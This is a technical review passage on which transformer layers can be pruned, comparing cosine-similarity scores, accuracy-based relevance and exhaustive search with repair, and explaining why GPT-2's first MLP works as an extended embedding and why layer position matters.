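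Healing can also hide differences between good and bad choices of layers. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, compared three ways of choosing layers, using a scale on which 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score. With a quarter of the layers gone, healed models scored 60.5 when layers were chosen by measured accuracy and 59.6 when they were chosen by cosine similarity, and even random choices were competitive. With half gone, the scores were 42.2 for measured accuracy, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random choices. A healed model that performs well after light pruning is therefore weak evidence that the removed layers were the least important ones. All of these scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported the best of up to ten rounds of training as judged on the test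 questions.

### Small turns with large effects

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a layer can be essential to the final prediction even if it barely changes the stream's direction, contrary to the assumption behind direction-based scores. For any set of distinct inputs with correct labels and any small positive ε, they construct a transformer that labels every input correctly and has a middle layer whose cosine score (the same quantity as BI) is ε, the lowest in the model. Without that layer, the transformer gets every label wrong.

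The construction works because the low-scoring layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify. Other layers score higher because they make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer. This proves that such transformers exist, but it doesn't show whether training produces anything similar.

Which layers can be pruned depends partly on the test. Removing layer 16 from the 32-layer model OLMo lowers accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets, and to chance level on ARC-Challenge, even though the layer's cosine score suggests low relevance. In the middle layers of three models, the correlation between a layer's cosine score and the damage from removing it had a strength of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo.

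Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the problem because it counts any rank but the exact one out of 28 as wrong, and a random order would be wrong in 96.4% of cases. When they counted only substantial errors, the figure was 53.6%.

The measure that they propose is the loss of accuracy itself:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

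The measure is 0 if deleting the layer changes nothing, 1 if performance falls to chance, and negative if the deletion helps. On this measure, a layer's relevance depends strongly on the task, whereas the cosine scores looked much the same for every dataset. For example, removing layer 23 from Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on a set of math problems and lowered it by about 6% on a coding dataset.

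Hinostroza and colleagues prune a model this way by removing the least relevant layer, measuring all the others again, and repeating. For each of eight benchmarks, they removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, using that benchmark's training questions to choose the layers. Average accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 59.5% for cosine similarity and 70.0% for the intact model. A single pruned model for all eight benchmarks averaged 65.0%, but only 50.2% when they measured relevance on web text alone. The method takes hours, compared with minutes for cosine similarity.

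These results weaken one of Gromov and colleagues' conclusions. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the HellaSwag and GSM8K tests on Llama-3-8B. When they chose which layers to remove by accuracy, the model still scored over 75% on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed, and GSM8K accuracy hardly changed after the first two deletions. So part of the immediate decline in the original experiment probably came from removing the wrong layers.

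The reliability of cosine scores also varies between models. As Chen and colleagues used BI to prune more layers, perplexity rose fairly gradually in Llama-2-7B but jumped in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after a critical number of deletions. Much of the early evidence for BI came from Llama-2, which may have made the score look more reliable than it is. To address this, *SimDiff* combines the cosine score with the size of the change a layer makes to the stream, which BI doesn't measure.

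### Exact search with and without repair

In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used exhaustive search to find the best layers to remove. To make this feasible, they grouped layers in pairs. Llama-3.1-8B has 16 such pairs, and there are fewer than 15,000 ways to remove up to six of them. Across four models, they tested about 53,000 sets of layers.

Su and colleagues tested each set twice, first with plain deletion and then with a linear repair similar to Bahri and colleagues' patch. The repair applies a linear map to the MLP output of the last layer before a gap. They fit the map to recordings from the intact model and merge it into existing weights, so it usually adds no parameters.

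Without repair, removing two nearby groups raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. This excess shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. Therefore, whenever four or more groups were removed, the best set consisted of two or three separate runs. Removing the best single block instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. Methods that always remove one block, such as Gromov and colleagues', cannot find the best set under these conditions.

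Repair reversed this result, and the best set of layers to remove became one block, or one block and a second run of adjacent layers. This is because a single map can make up for much of the joint effect of neighbouring layers. The table gives perplexities for Llama-3.1-8B with 12 of its 32 layers removed.

| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 13.7 |
| Best set for plain deletion, without repair | 84.2 |
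| The same set, with repair | 44.1 |
| Block with the smallest cosine distance, with repair | 94.0 |
| Best set for repair, with repair | 35.1 |

Across all four models, the set of layers chosen by cosine similarity was 11% to 189% worse than the best repaired set. How safely a layer can be removed therefore depends partly on what the experimenter does after removing it.

The answer also depends on the measure that guides the search. The exhaustive search used perplexity. To remove larger numbers of layers, Su and colleagues used a faster search that removes one layer at a time and tests each candidate after repair. They ran it once to minimise perplexity on Wikipedia text and once to do well on MMLU questions, and compared the results with BI. Each pruned model in the next table has lost a quarter of its layers and received the same kind of repair.

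| Model | How the layers were chosen | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intact model | 13.7 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lowest BI | 39.4 | 67.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Search for low perplexity | 22.6 | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Search for MMLU accuracy | – | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Intact model | 15.0 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Lowest BI | 48.2 | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Search for low perplexity | 21.9 | 24.7% |
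| Qwen3-14B | Search for MMLU accuracy | – | 75.1% |

In both models, the layers whose removal raised perplexity least included middle layers that MMLU accuracy depended on. Without them, the models scored close to chance on MMLU, although they predicted Wikipedia text much better than the BI-pruned models did. A middle layer that seems dispensable when measured by perplexity may therefore be essential for answering exam questions, and the deep layers that BI removes matter more for perplexity than for MMLU.

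### Why the first and last layers survive

Pruned models usually keep their first and last layers. This is evidence that those layers are important only if the pruning method was free to remove them but kept them because removing them did measurable harm.

| Method | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gromov and colleagues, smallest distance | Could go, depending on the angle | Could go, depending on the angle |
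| Gromov and colleagues, deepest layers | Safe until all deeper candidates are gone | Protected by rule |
| Men and colleagues, BI | Could go, depending on the angle | Could go, depending on the angle |
| Chen and colleagues, *SimDiff* | Could go, depending on angle and size of change | Could go, depending on angle and size of change |
| Hinostroza and colleagues, pruning by accuracy | Ranked by measured harm | Ranked by measured harm |
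| Su and colleagues, exhaustive search without repair | Ranked by measured harm | Ranked by measured harm |
| Su and colleagues, search with repair | Protected by rule | Ranked by measured harm |
| Shrestha and colleagues, removal from the end | Safe because removal starts at the other end | Removed first |

Some analyses also leave out layers at the ends of the network. Hinostroza and colleagues excluded the first two and last two layers from their correlations because these were obviously relevant and behaved as outliers. Shrestha and colleagues generally left layer 0 out of their single-layer charts because deleting it from the model gave such poor results. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean the published comparisons provide little information about the excluded layers.

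The best pruning evidence on the first layer comes from the exhaustive search without repair. In all four models, removing the first group of two layers alone more than doubled perplexity, and every best set included that group. The search with repair protects the first layer by rule, for the practical reason that the repair needs an earlier layer to hold the map.

Pruning by a direction-based score does not always keep the layers near the start. On Qwen3.8-27B, a 64-layer hybrid model, the cosine criterion selected the first layers for removal, although layer 0 presumably stayed because of the repair. Removing 16 layers by this criterion gave a perplexity of 28.7, compared with 13.3 when Su and colleagues chose the layers by measured loss.

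The evidence on the last layer is mixed. When Men and colleagues deleted it from Llama-2-7B, perplexity on book passages rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, and deleting only its attention raised it to 7.65. Basu and colleagues found less harm when they removed two layers from the end of the same model. Their pair may not have included the very last layer, or the difference may come from the text used for testing.

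Yet models can do well on multiple-choice tests without their last layer. When Men and colleagues compared pruning orders, pruning backwards from the last layer gave good results on MMLU but relatively poor perplexity.

Shrestha and colleagues' healed models show the same pattern. After losing the last quarter of its layers, Mistral-7B retained 85% of its multiple-choice performance and 48% of its performance on writing tasks, slightly more than the 82% and 42% it retained after BI pruning. Llama-3.1-8B retained 90% of its multiple-choice performance under both methods, but on writing tasks it retained only 37% after losing its last layers, compared with 63% after BI pruning. On XSum, it retained 3% after losing its last layers and 75% after BI pruning.

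## Why does GPT-2's first MLP act as part of the embedding?

Later layers in GPT-2 seem to identify each token more by the output of MLP0, the MLP in layer 0, than by the vector the embedding gives it. If so, deleting layer 0 leaves the other layers with the embedding but without the vector they use to tell tokens apart. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, the 12-layer version, and from two studies that were mainly about attention.

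### Knocking out MLP0

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 Small completes the kind of sentence used in the Mamba study, in which Mary and John go out together and John then gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary". The paper's main measure is the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the other one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the intact model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

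They then knocked out one MLP at a time, replacing its output with its average over sentences that have the same structure but three unrelated names. At the position of "Mary", this average still indicates that the token is a name, but not which name. Knocking out MLP0 reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary". Knocking out any other single MLP had little effect.

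The other MLPs matter as a group. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all eleven and kept MLP0, the logit difference fell to −1.1, a similar effect to knocking out MLP0 alone. The later MLPs can apparently make up for the loss of any one of them, but not for the loss of MLP0.

The knockout left the embedding intact, so the vectors for "Mary" and "John" were still in the residual stream. A model that identified names by those vectors should still have worked. The logit difference also changed sign, whereas it would have been close to zero if the model had lost all trace of the names. The model now favoured "John", perhaps because that name occurs twice in the sentence and a cruder form of copying took over.

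A second test in the same study examined three attention heads in layers 9 and 10 that copy the right name into the prediction. Attention heads are the units that work side by side within an attention part. To check that these three copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name just after MLP0, skipped the layers in between, and applied each head's weights and then the unembedding. For all three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The information these heads use to copy names is therefore already in the stream at the end of layer 0. But the stream then contains both the embedding and MLP0's output, so this test cannot separate their contributions.

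### Removing the embedding instead

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, report the opposite experiment, which they credit to Ryan Greenblatt. They let layer 0 run normally and then subtract the token's embedding from the stream. In GPT-2, the stream that leaves layer 0 is

x(1) = e + p + a + m

where e is the token's embedding, p is the vector for its position, a is the output of the first attention part and m is the output of MLP0. In the experiment, layers 1 to 11 receive x(1) − e.

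On the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 web documents, the average loss went from 3.047 to 3.044. In perplexity, that is a change from 21.05 to 20.99. The improvement is tiny, but the absence of any damage is striking. Once MLP0 has run, GPT-2 Small can do without the vector that MLP0 started from. (GPT-2 has no weight that switches the embedding off after layer 0, which may be why training had not already made this small gain.)

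The subtraction might be harmless simply because e is a small part of x(1). According to Basu and colleagues, layer 0 makes the stream in GPT-2 Small about eleven times as long. The knockout makes this explanation less of a concern, because it shows that the model depends on m and cannot use e instead.

The embedding also seems to fade in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) split the input of each MLP into the embedding and everything the network had added to it. The embedding had a length of about 3.1, while the added part grew from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. The two parts had a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. If that similarity holds at every depth, the added part cancels about 70% of the embedding at layer 1 (a component of −2.2 along the embedding's direction) and all of it at layer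 23 (−3.4).

### One token, two vectors

With attention ablated, MLP0's output depends only on the token, and McDougall and colleagues call this output the effective embedding. Like the ordinary embedding, it is a table with one vector per vocabulary token. They needed it to explain a single attention head in layer 10.

After "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The layer-10 head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next token, which helps the correct word, "war". To do this, the head has to match a prediction of "love" in one token's residual stream with the presence of "love" in another's. The prediction is represented by the unembedding vector for "love", which in GPT-2 is also its embedding vector, so the head can't tell from the embedding alone whether "love" is the current token or the predicted next one.

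The head's weights suggest that it uses different vectors for predictions and for earlier text. McDougall and colleagues used those weights to compare every token's unembedding vector, on the prediction side, with every token's effective embedding, on the earlier-text side. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a token's best match was itself. The match was much weaker when they used the effective embedding on both sides, so the head does more than match similar vectors.

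They also traced the source of this head's preference for one name over the other in sentences like those Wang and colleagues used. MLP0 contributed more than any other component to the part of this preference that comes from the earlier text.

### Why tied embeddings might be the cause

The usual explanation is that GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so it uses the same vector for a token at the input and the output. This vector has to distinguish the token from all others at the input and determine how strongly a given residual stream predicts it at the output. Because the embedding stays in the stream, it also affects the prediction directly, in two unhelpful ways.

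In a two-dimensional model, "Barack" might have the vector (2, 1) and "Obama" the vector (1, 2). Without any layers or normalisation, the model scores each possible next token by the dot product of that token's vector with the current token's vector.

| Current token | Score for "Barack" | Score for "Obama" |
|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | 5 | 4 |
| "Obama" | 4 | 5 |

The first problem is that each token mainly predicts itself, although text rarely repeats a word immediately. The second is that the table is symmetric, because a dot product doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. "Obama" after "Barack" therefore gets the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". Elhage and colleagues showed that, for this reason, a tied model with no layers cannot fully capture which words follow which.

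MLP0 can fix both problems. If it adds (−2, 2) to the stream at "Barack", the stream becomes (0, 3) and the scores become 3 for "Barack" and 6 for "Obama". In a real model with hundreds of dimensions, MLP0 can also write the token's identity in directions that later layers can use without making the model predict the same token again. Re-encoding the token early helps because every later layer can use the new version.

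McDougall and colleagues say only that tying may change how GPT-2 learns certain tasks, and they introduce the effective embedding to allow for this. They also consider whether heads like the one in layer 10 arise to stop tied models from repeating the current token. But they found similar heads in Pythia, which has untied embeddings, so tying cannot be the whole reason for those heads. The effect was weaker in Pythia. This might be because its embeddings are untied, but the Pythia models were also trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training.

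### Comparing tied and untied models

The direct test would be to repeat the knockout and the subtraction on two models that differ only in whether they tie their embeddings. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test by comparing the embedding tables of tied and untied models. It uses OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters that exists in both versions. The researchers fitted a linear map from each of the untied model's two tables to the tied model's single table, then measured how closely the mapped vectors matched the tied model's vectors for the same tokens.

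The tied table was more like an output table than an input table. Its average cosine similarity was 0.719 with the untied unembedding and 0.525 with the untied embedding. For another pair, GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied), the figures were 0.637 and 0.507. Lopardo and colleagues trace this bias to early training, when the shared table receives much larger updates from its output role than from its input role. Scaling up the input-role updates reduced the bias.

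They also used the tuned lens, a method that learns a linear map at each layer to estimate the model's final predictions from the residual stream. Before any layer had run, the KL divergence between the estimated and final predictions was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap between the two models persisted through the early layers and then narrowed.

This is expected if tying gives the first layers a poor input representation that they have to convert. However, the comparison covers only the embedding tables and what a lens can recover, so it doesn't show whether the model depends more on MLP0 when the embeddings are tied. The two OLMo models were also trained on different versions of the same dataset.

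Tying the input and output embeddings does not seem necessary for the first layer to be vital. Lad and colleagues found that deleting layer 0 was as catastrophic in the untied Pythia models as in GPT-2. An untied embedding may also need processing, but for a different reason. Lopardo and colleagues found that the input table in the untied OLMo had changed little after 20,000 training steps. Its cosine similarity to its random starting values was 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the output table. If the input table stays close to random, it identifies tokens but contains little about their meaning, so the first layers have to supply the rest.

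### What the first MLP receives

Pythia's first MLP comes closer to a literal embedding than GPT-2's, although the idea of an extended embedding comes from work on GPT-2. With LN for the normalisation, the outputs of the two are

GPT-2: m = MLP0(LN(e + p + a))

Pythia: m = MLP0(LN(e))

Pythia's formula has no a because of the parallel design, and no p because Pythia handles position inside the attention part. A lookup table with one row per vocabulary token could therefore replace Pythia's first MLP without changing the model's output, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP's output for the same token can differ from sentence to sentence. To get one vector per token, McDougall and colleagues had to ablate GPT-2's first attention part, so GPT-2 never computes the effective embedding on ordinary text.

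*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studies how much context GPT-2's first attention layer brings in by analyzing the model's weights without running it. The paper splits the attention score between two tokens into six terms to examine the effect of the words separately from that of their positions.

Some heads in layer 0 match pieces of the same word or name. In one head, the highest-scoring earlier token for "tarian" was "Liber", as in "Libertarian". In another, "Jackson" matched "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues scored each head on how well it picks out tokens that form a word or phrase with the current one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the 12 heads scored 0.88, and four scored below 0.5. The position terms favour nearby tokens, whatever the words are.

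So when "Liber" comes just before "tarian", MLP0 probably receives information about both. An effective embedding of "tarian" leaves out "Liber" because it is computed from "tarian" alone. However, the weights only show where the attention would go, not how much MLP0 uses that information.

In the names task, for example, two heads in layer 0 help to detect that "John" has already occurred in the sentence, before MLP0 takes its input. Knocking out MLP0 may therefore have removed some information about repetition as well as the identity of the names, so part of the damage may have been unrelated to MLP0's role as an embedding.

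### How well the effective embedding stands in for the real input

McDougall and colleagues tested their own approximation on the layer-10 head. They chose the predictions for which the head was most useful and, for each, the two earlier tokens with the most attention. They then kept only the part of the head's input along the effective embedding at those tokens, and measured the change in attention.

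The median change in attention was −0.09, and in a quarter of cases attention fell by 0.19 or more. These drops are large relative to the original average attention to these tokens, which was 0.21. McDougall and colleagues conclude that the effective embedding does not faithfully capture the head's attention.

They then ran the model so that each token could attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text, and used the residual stream just before the layer-10 head as a fuller substitute. This stream still contains nothing about the neighbouring words, but it includes whatever the layers after MLP0 add about the token itself. The median change shrank to −0.06, so part of the token's identity comes from layers after MLP0. The rest of the shortfall presumably comes from context.

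This is a demanding test of one head near the end of the model, on the cases where that head matters most. Its result is consistent with the subtraction test, which shows that layers after layer 0 don't need the embedding. Those layers can still use more than MLP0's output.

### Compressing a single matrix

Basu and colleagues instead damaged MLP0 by compressing its weights. An MLP in GPT-2 Small multiplies its input of 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and uses a second matrix to get back to 768. Compressing only the first of these matrices in layer 0 raised perplexity from 23 to 459,927. Guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so the compressed matrix gave the later layers inputs that led to confident wrong predictions, rather than just depriving them of information.

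Basu and colleagues compressed the MLP severely, at a setting they call 5% sparsity and rank 32. The 5% must be the share of weights they kept, since the damage was far smaller at higher percentages. They set about 95% of the weights to zero and approximated the remainder with a matrix of rank 32, which responds to only 32 independent directions of its 768-dimensional input. Tokens that differ only in the other directions therefore look the same to the rest of the MLP. At a milder setting, 50% and rank 256, perplexity rose only to 36.1.

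The method was also crude, because it chose the weights to keep without running the model on sample text. With a method that does use sample text, removing half of the weights from one type of matrix at a time raised perplexity by at most 1.0. The first matrix of the MLP was still the most sensitive type.

In GPT-2 Medium, the sensitivity was confined to layer 0. Harshly compressing the same matrix raised perplexity from 19.9 to 315,029 in layer 0, but only to 20.9 in layer 1. This fits the idea that MLP0 has a role no other MLP has. GPT-2 Small fits it less well, because compressing the matching matrix in layer 1 or layer 2 also raised perplexity by more than 1,000. From layer 3 onwards, the increase was less than 4.

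Mistral-7B seemed to be immune, since making any single layer 90% sparse raised its perplexity by no more than 33. Basu and colleagues contrast this with GPT-2's collapse at 5%, but the 90% seems to be the share of weights removed from Mistral, while the 5% seems to be the share kept in GPT-2. If so, GPT-2 had lost more of its weights than Mistral and had also undergone the rank reduction.

A separate test gives a fairer comparison. They pruned weights throughout layer 0 in six models, using the same method. They tried removing from 50% to 99% of the weights, and the table shows the largest share they could remove before perplexity rose by 100 or more.

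| Model | Numbers in the residual stream | Share of layer 0 that can go |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 50% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 60% |
| LFM2-2.6B | 2,560 | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 95% |

Layer 0 fails in every model once the pruning is severe enough, but wider models tolerate more pruning. This may be because wider matrices have more redundant weights, so the trend is weak evidence about whether the layer's function differs between models.

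When Basu and colleagues prune half of the weights throughout Qwen3-8B, its perplexity rises from about 10 to 445,497. They suggest that tied embeddings are one reason for this collapse. But Lopardo and colleagues list Qwen3-8B as untied, and if that is correct, the collapse is not evidence about tying.

### Replacing MLP0 with a linear map

Balogh tested how well a linear map could replace each MLP. For one layer at a time, Balogh recorded the MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted the linear map that best predicts the outputs from the inputs, and replaced the MLP with this map. Unlike a knockout, this replacement keeps much of the information about the token and removes only what depends on the MLP's nonlinear function.

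The table shows the resulting increases in perplexity. In the three smaller Pythia models, Balogh tested only five or six layers each.

| Model | First MLP | Costliest MLP tested | Cheapest MLP tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | – | +12.3% (layer 23, the last) | +1.6% (layer 8) |
| GPT-2 Large | +1.77% | +3.7% (layer 31) | +0.38% (layer 5) |
| Pythia-160M | +16.9% | +117.9% (layer 2) | +8.6% (layer 5) |
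| Pythia-410M | +9.5% | +28.6% (layer 6) | +3.1% (layer 12) |
| Pythia-1B | +27.1% | +31.7% (layer 2) | +7.4% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-2.8B | +513.2% | +513.2% (layer 0) | +1.9% (layer 10) |

Replacing the first MLP is catastrophic in only one of these models, Pythia-2.8B. Balogh says that replacing the first layer of GPT-2 Medium is also catastrophic and that the pattern holds across model sizes. However, the GPT-2 Medium tests covered only layers 1 to 23, which leaves out the first layer (layer 0), and the result for GPT-2 Large contradicts the claim. Replacing middle layers did little damage in both families of larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 degraded performance by less than 4%.

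A linear version of the first MLP is nearly good enough in GPT-2 Large, but the MLP is still important, since deleting layer 0 was catastrophic in every GPT-2 model that Lad and colleagues tested. This result fits the idea of an extended embedding. Multiplying every row of an embedding table by a fixed matrix gives another embedding table, and such a matrix is enough to make the input vectors differ from the output vectors. In the "Barack" and "Obama" example, it could remove both the self-prediction and the symmetry.

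Pythia-2.8B does not tie its input and output embeddings, so its first MLP has no tying to compensate for, yet that MLP still depends heavily on being nonlinear. It must therefore do more than apply a fixed linear map to the embedding. It may compute facts about each token that are not linear in the embedding, as a lookup table could.

Balogh's explanation is that GPT-2's MLPs run after attention has already done some of the processing, whereas Pythia's MLPs run in parallel with attention and have to do more on their own. But this doesn't explain the jump from 27% in Pythia-1B to 513% in Pythia-2.8B, since the two models have the same design. Balogh tested no model between those sizes.

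### What the re-encoding explains about deletion

These findings suggest what goes wrong when layer 0 is removed from GPT-2 Small. Layers 1 to 11 receive only e + p. They don't need e, and they lack m, without which the model fails even on a simple task with names.

The account also makes it more likely that Lad and colleagues' swap of layers 0 and 1 failed because layer 1 cannot use a raw embedding. The change to layer 0's input may have contributed too.

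GPT-2 learned the re-encoding that MLP0 performs, but losing it is so harmful partly because eleven later layers depend on it. The knockout and the subtraction test show that later layers use MLP0's output. They don't show how much of the damage comes from the layer's position, because neither measures the harm from losing an equally large but less specialised output in the same place.

Tied embeddings may not explain why the first layer is vital in other models. They cannot be the reason in the image transformers that Bhojanapalli and colleagues studied, because those models have no unembedding that could share weights with the input embedding.

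## How much of the pattern would position alone predict?

Even if every layer of a transformer did equally useful work, deleting layer 0 might still do the most damage, because all the other layers come after it. Researchers have given three reasons to expect a layer's position to matter: the number of paths through the layer, the number of layers downstream of it, and the length of the residual stream vector it writes to. These lead to different predictions, and none alone matches the measured pattern.

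### Paths through the network

The embedding and unembedding are the clearest cases, since every path from input to output begins at one and ends at the other. If the embedding is all zeros, any two texts of the same length produce the same residual streams, and the model can do no better than predict common tokens. Without the unembedding, it can't score any token. This is true of every transformer, trained or untrained, so no experiment is needed to show it.

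The input has to enter the network somewhere, but training determines which parts of the network need the embedding. In GPT-2 Small, subtracting the embedding after layer 0 did no harm, so only layer 0 needs it in its raw form.

Layers are different because the skip connection lets the signal go around them. Veit and colleagues describe a residual network with n blocks as a collection of 2^n paths, one for each choice of which blocks to pass through and which to skip. For three linear layers with matrices A, B and C, the output for an input x is

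x + Ax + Bx + Cx + BAx + CAx + CBx + CBAx

Each matrix appears in four of the eight terms. Deleting the first layer leaves x + Bx + Cx + CBx, and deleting the last leaves x + Ax + Bx + BAx. Likewise, deleting one of n layers removes half of the 2^n paths, whatever the layer's position.

Giving more weight to some path lengths than to others does not change this. Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient during training in their 110-layer network came from short paths, only 10 to 34 layers deep. But every block lies on the same number of paths of any given length, because if a path passes through k of the n blocks, including a given one, there are (n−1 choose k−1) ways to pick the others.

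If we count attention and the MLP separately, deleting any layer of a given model still removes the same fraction of paths. In GPT-2, a path can go through or around attention, then through or around the MLP, so deleting a layer removes three quarters of the paths. In Pythia, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, a path goes through one of them or around both, so deleting a layer removes two thirds.

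Path counting therefore predicts equal damage whichever layer is deleted. Veit and colleagues found roughly this in image classifiers, except at the downsampling blocks, and it roughly fits the middle layers of many transformers, but not layer 0. Path counting also predicts the amount of damage poorly. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks in the image classifier leaves only one in 1,024 of the paths, yet the network classified about 80% of the images correctly. Real layers are nonlinear, so the output is not a plain sum over paths, and some paths matter far more than others.

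### Layers downstream of the deletion

Every layer lies on the same number of paths, but earlier layers have fewer routes leading into them and more leading out. In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, one route leads into layer 0 and 2,048 lead from it to the output, while the reverse is true for layer 11. Deleting a layer affects only what comes after it, so Gromov and colleagues expected early deletions to do more harm.

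Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, give a formula for this downstream effect. It is a first-order approximation, which treats each later layer as if it responded to changes in proportion to their size. The derivation has four steps:

1. Without layer l, the stream entering layer l+1 is x(l) instead of x(l) + f_l. The change is −f_l.
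2. The skip connection carries this change past layer l+1. The layer's own output also changes, by about J_{l+1} times the change in its input. J_{l+1} is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. After layer l+1, the total change is −(I + J_{l+1}) f_l, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Every later layer multiplies the change by a factor of the same kind. At the end of the network, the change is −(I + J_{L−1}) … (I + J_{l+1}) f_l.
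4. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the final stream. The change in the loss is the dot product of g with the change in the stream:

change in loss ≈ −g · (I + J_{L−1}) … (I + J_{l+1}) f_l

The formula has a minus sign because deletion subtracts f_l, though Abbes and colleagues write it without one. Deleting a layer raises the loss if the layer's output, once propagated to the end of the network, points against the gradient.

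In the three-layer example from the first section, the layers respond linearly, so the formula is exact. Layers 1 and 2 each multiply an earlier change by 1.5, so deleting layer 0 lowers the output by 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75.

A change at an early layer passes through more later layers, so its effect is a product of more factors. If every later layer enlarged a change by 10%, a change at layer 0 of a 12-layer model would grow by a factor of 1.1^11, or about 2.9, while a change at layer 11 would not grow. But later layers can also shrink a change, and if each reduced it by 10%, only 31% of the change at layer 0 would remain. Abbes and colleagues acknowledge that the product can amplify, suppress, rotate or cancel a change (self-repair is one form of cancellation), and they describe the advantage of early layers as a bias, not a rule.

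Early layers need not matter more, even when later layers amplify changes. Suppose each of the three layers adds half of its input to the stream, which starts at 1. The stream then takes the values 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375, and deleting any one layer reduces the final value to 2.25. Layer 0 adds only 0.5, but the later layers enlarge this to 1.125, the same amount that layer 2 adds directly.

### Why downstream reach cannot explain a sudden drop

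The products for layers 0 and 1 differ by a single factor, I + J_1. With 10% growth per layer, a change at layer 0 grows by a factor of 2.9 and one at layer 1 by 2.6. Reach therefore predicts a gradual decline in sensitivity to damage, but in GPT-2 sensitivity drops sharply right after layer 0. Reach alone could produce that drop only if layer 1 amplified changes enormously, which would reflect what layer 1 had learned rather than its position. In Llama-2-7B, deleting layer 1 is also catastrophic, so the drop comes later, but it is no more gradual.

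Reach also implies that the last layer should be among the safest to delete, since no layers follow it. That fits the results for Pythia 6.9B, but Abbes and colleagues list the last layer among the deletions that typically do the most harm in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The other harmful deletions are scattered across layers 0, 1, 2, 7 and 14 in Llama and layers 0, 1, 6 and 45 to 48 in Qwen.

The formula is also least reliable where the deletion is largest, because its error grows with the square of the layer's output. Layer 0 often makes the largest change relative to the stream. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approximation in GPT-2 Small. They copied parts of the residual stream from one prompt to another, measured the effect on the output, and compared it with an estimate from the gradient. They used 480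 prompts about two people, such as Mary and John, going out together.

Such estimates were already known to be poor for the residual stream, and normalisation was the suspected main cause. Baroni and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a version of the model that divides by a fixed number instead of each token's standard deviation. The estimates did not improve, so other nonlinear parts of the model must account for much of the error. Copying a stream between prompts differs from deleting a layer, but both can make changes too large for a linear approximation.

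Normalisation matters for direct effects on the output. Baroni and colleagues estimated the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small on the score of the correct token while holding the final normalisation fixed. The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect. In the version of the model without normalisation, the error was zero. So even for the last layer, where the product of Jacobians disappears, a linear estimate can be far off.

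### A theorem about early layers

Abbes and colleagues also try to prove that most of the damage should come from the early half of a transformer. They add up the loss increases from deleting each layer separately, and derive a lower bound on the early half's share of the total:

κ / (κ + L(1 + β)^L)

Here L is the number of layers, β limits how strongly a layer responds to a change in its input, and κ is the ratio of the length of layer 0's output to that of any other layer. (The proof also absorbs some constants into κ.)

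The bound gets weaker as the model gets deeper, and for deep models it is very weak. With 32 layers, β = 0.1 and κ = 10, it guarantees only that the early half accounts for at least 1.5% of the damage. If every layer contributed equally, the early half would account for 50%.

A more basic problem is that the argument assumes layer 0's output is larger than the other layers' outputs, which an explanation based on position would need to derive. Abbes and colleagues support this assumption by citing the large share of the damage that comes from deleting layer 0. But the assumption is supposed to explain that damage, so the argument is circular.

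### The length of the residual stream

Layers that write outputs of the same length can still have very different effects on the stream's direction. This matters in a pre-norm model because later layers respond to the stream's direction and not to its length. If an update is perpendicular to the stream, the angle by which it turns the stream is the arctangent of the update's length divided by the stream's length. For an update of length 2:

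| Length of the stream before | Length after | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 63° |
| 11 | 11.18 | 10° |
| 100 | 100.02 | 1° |

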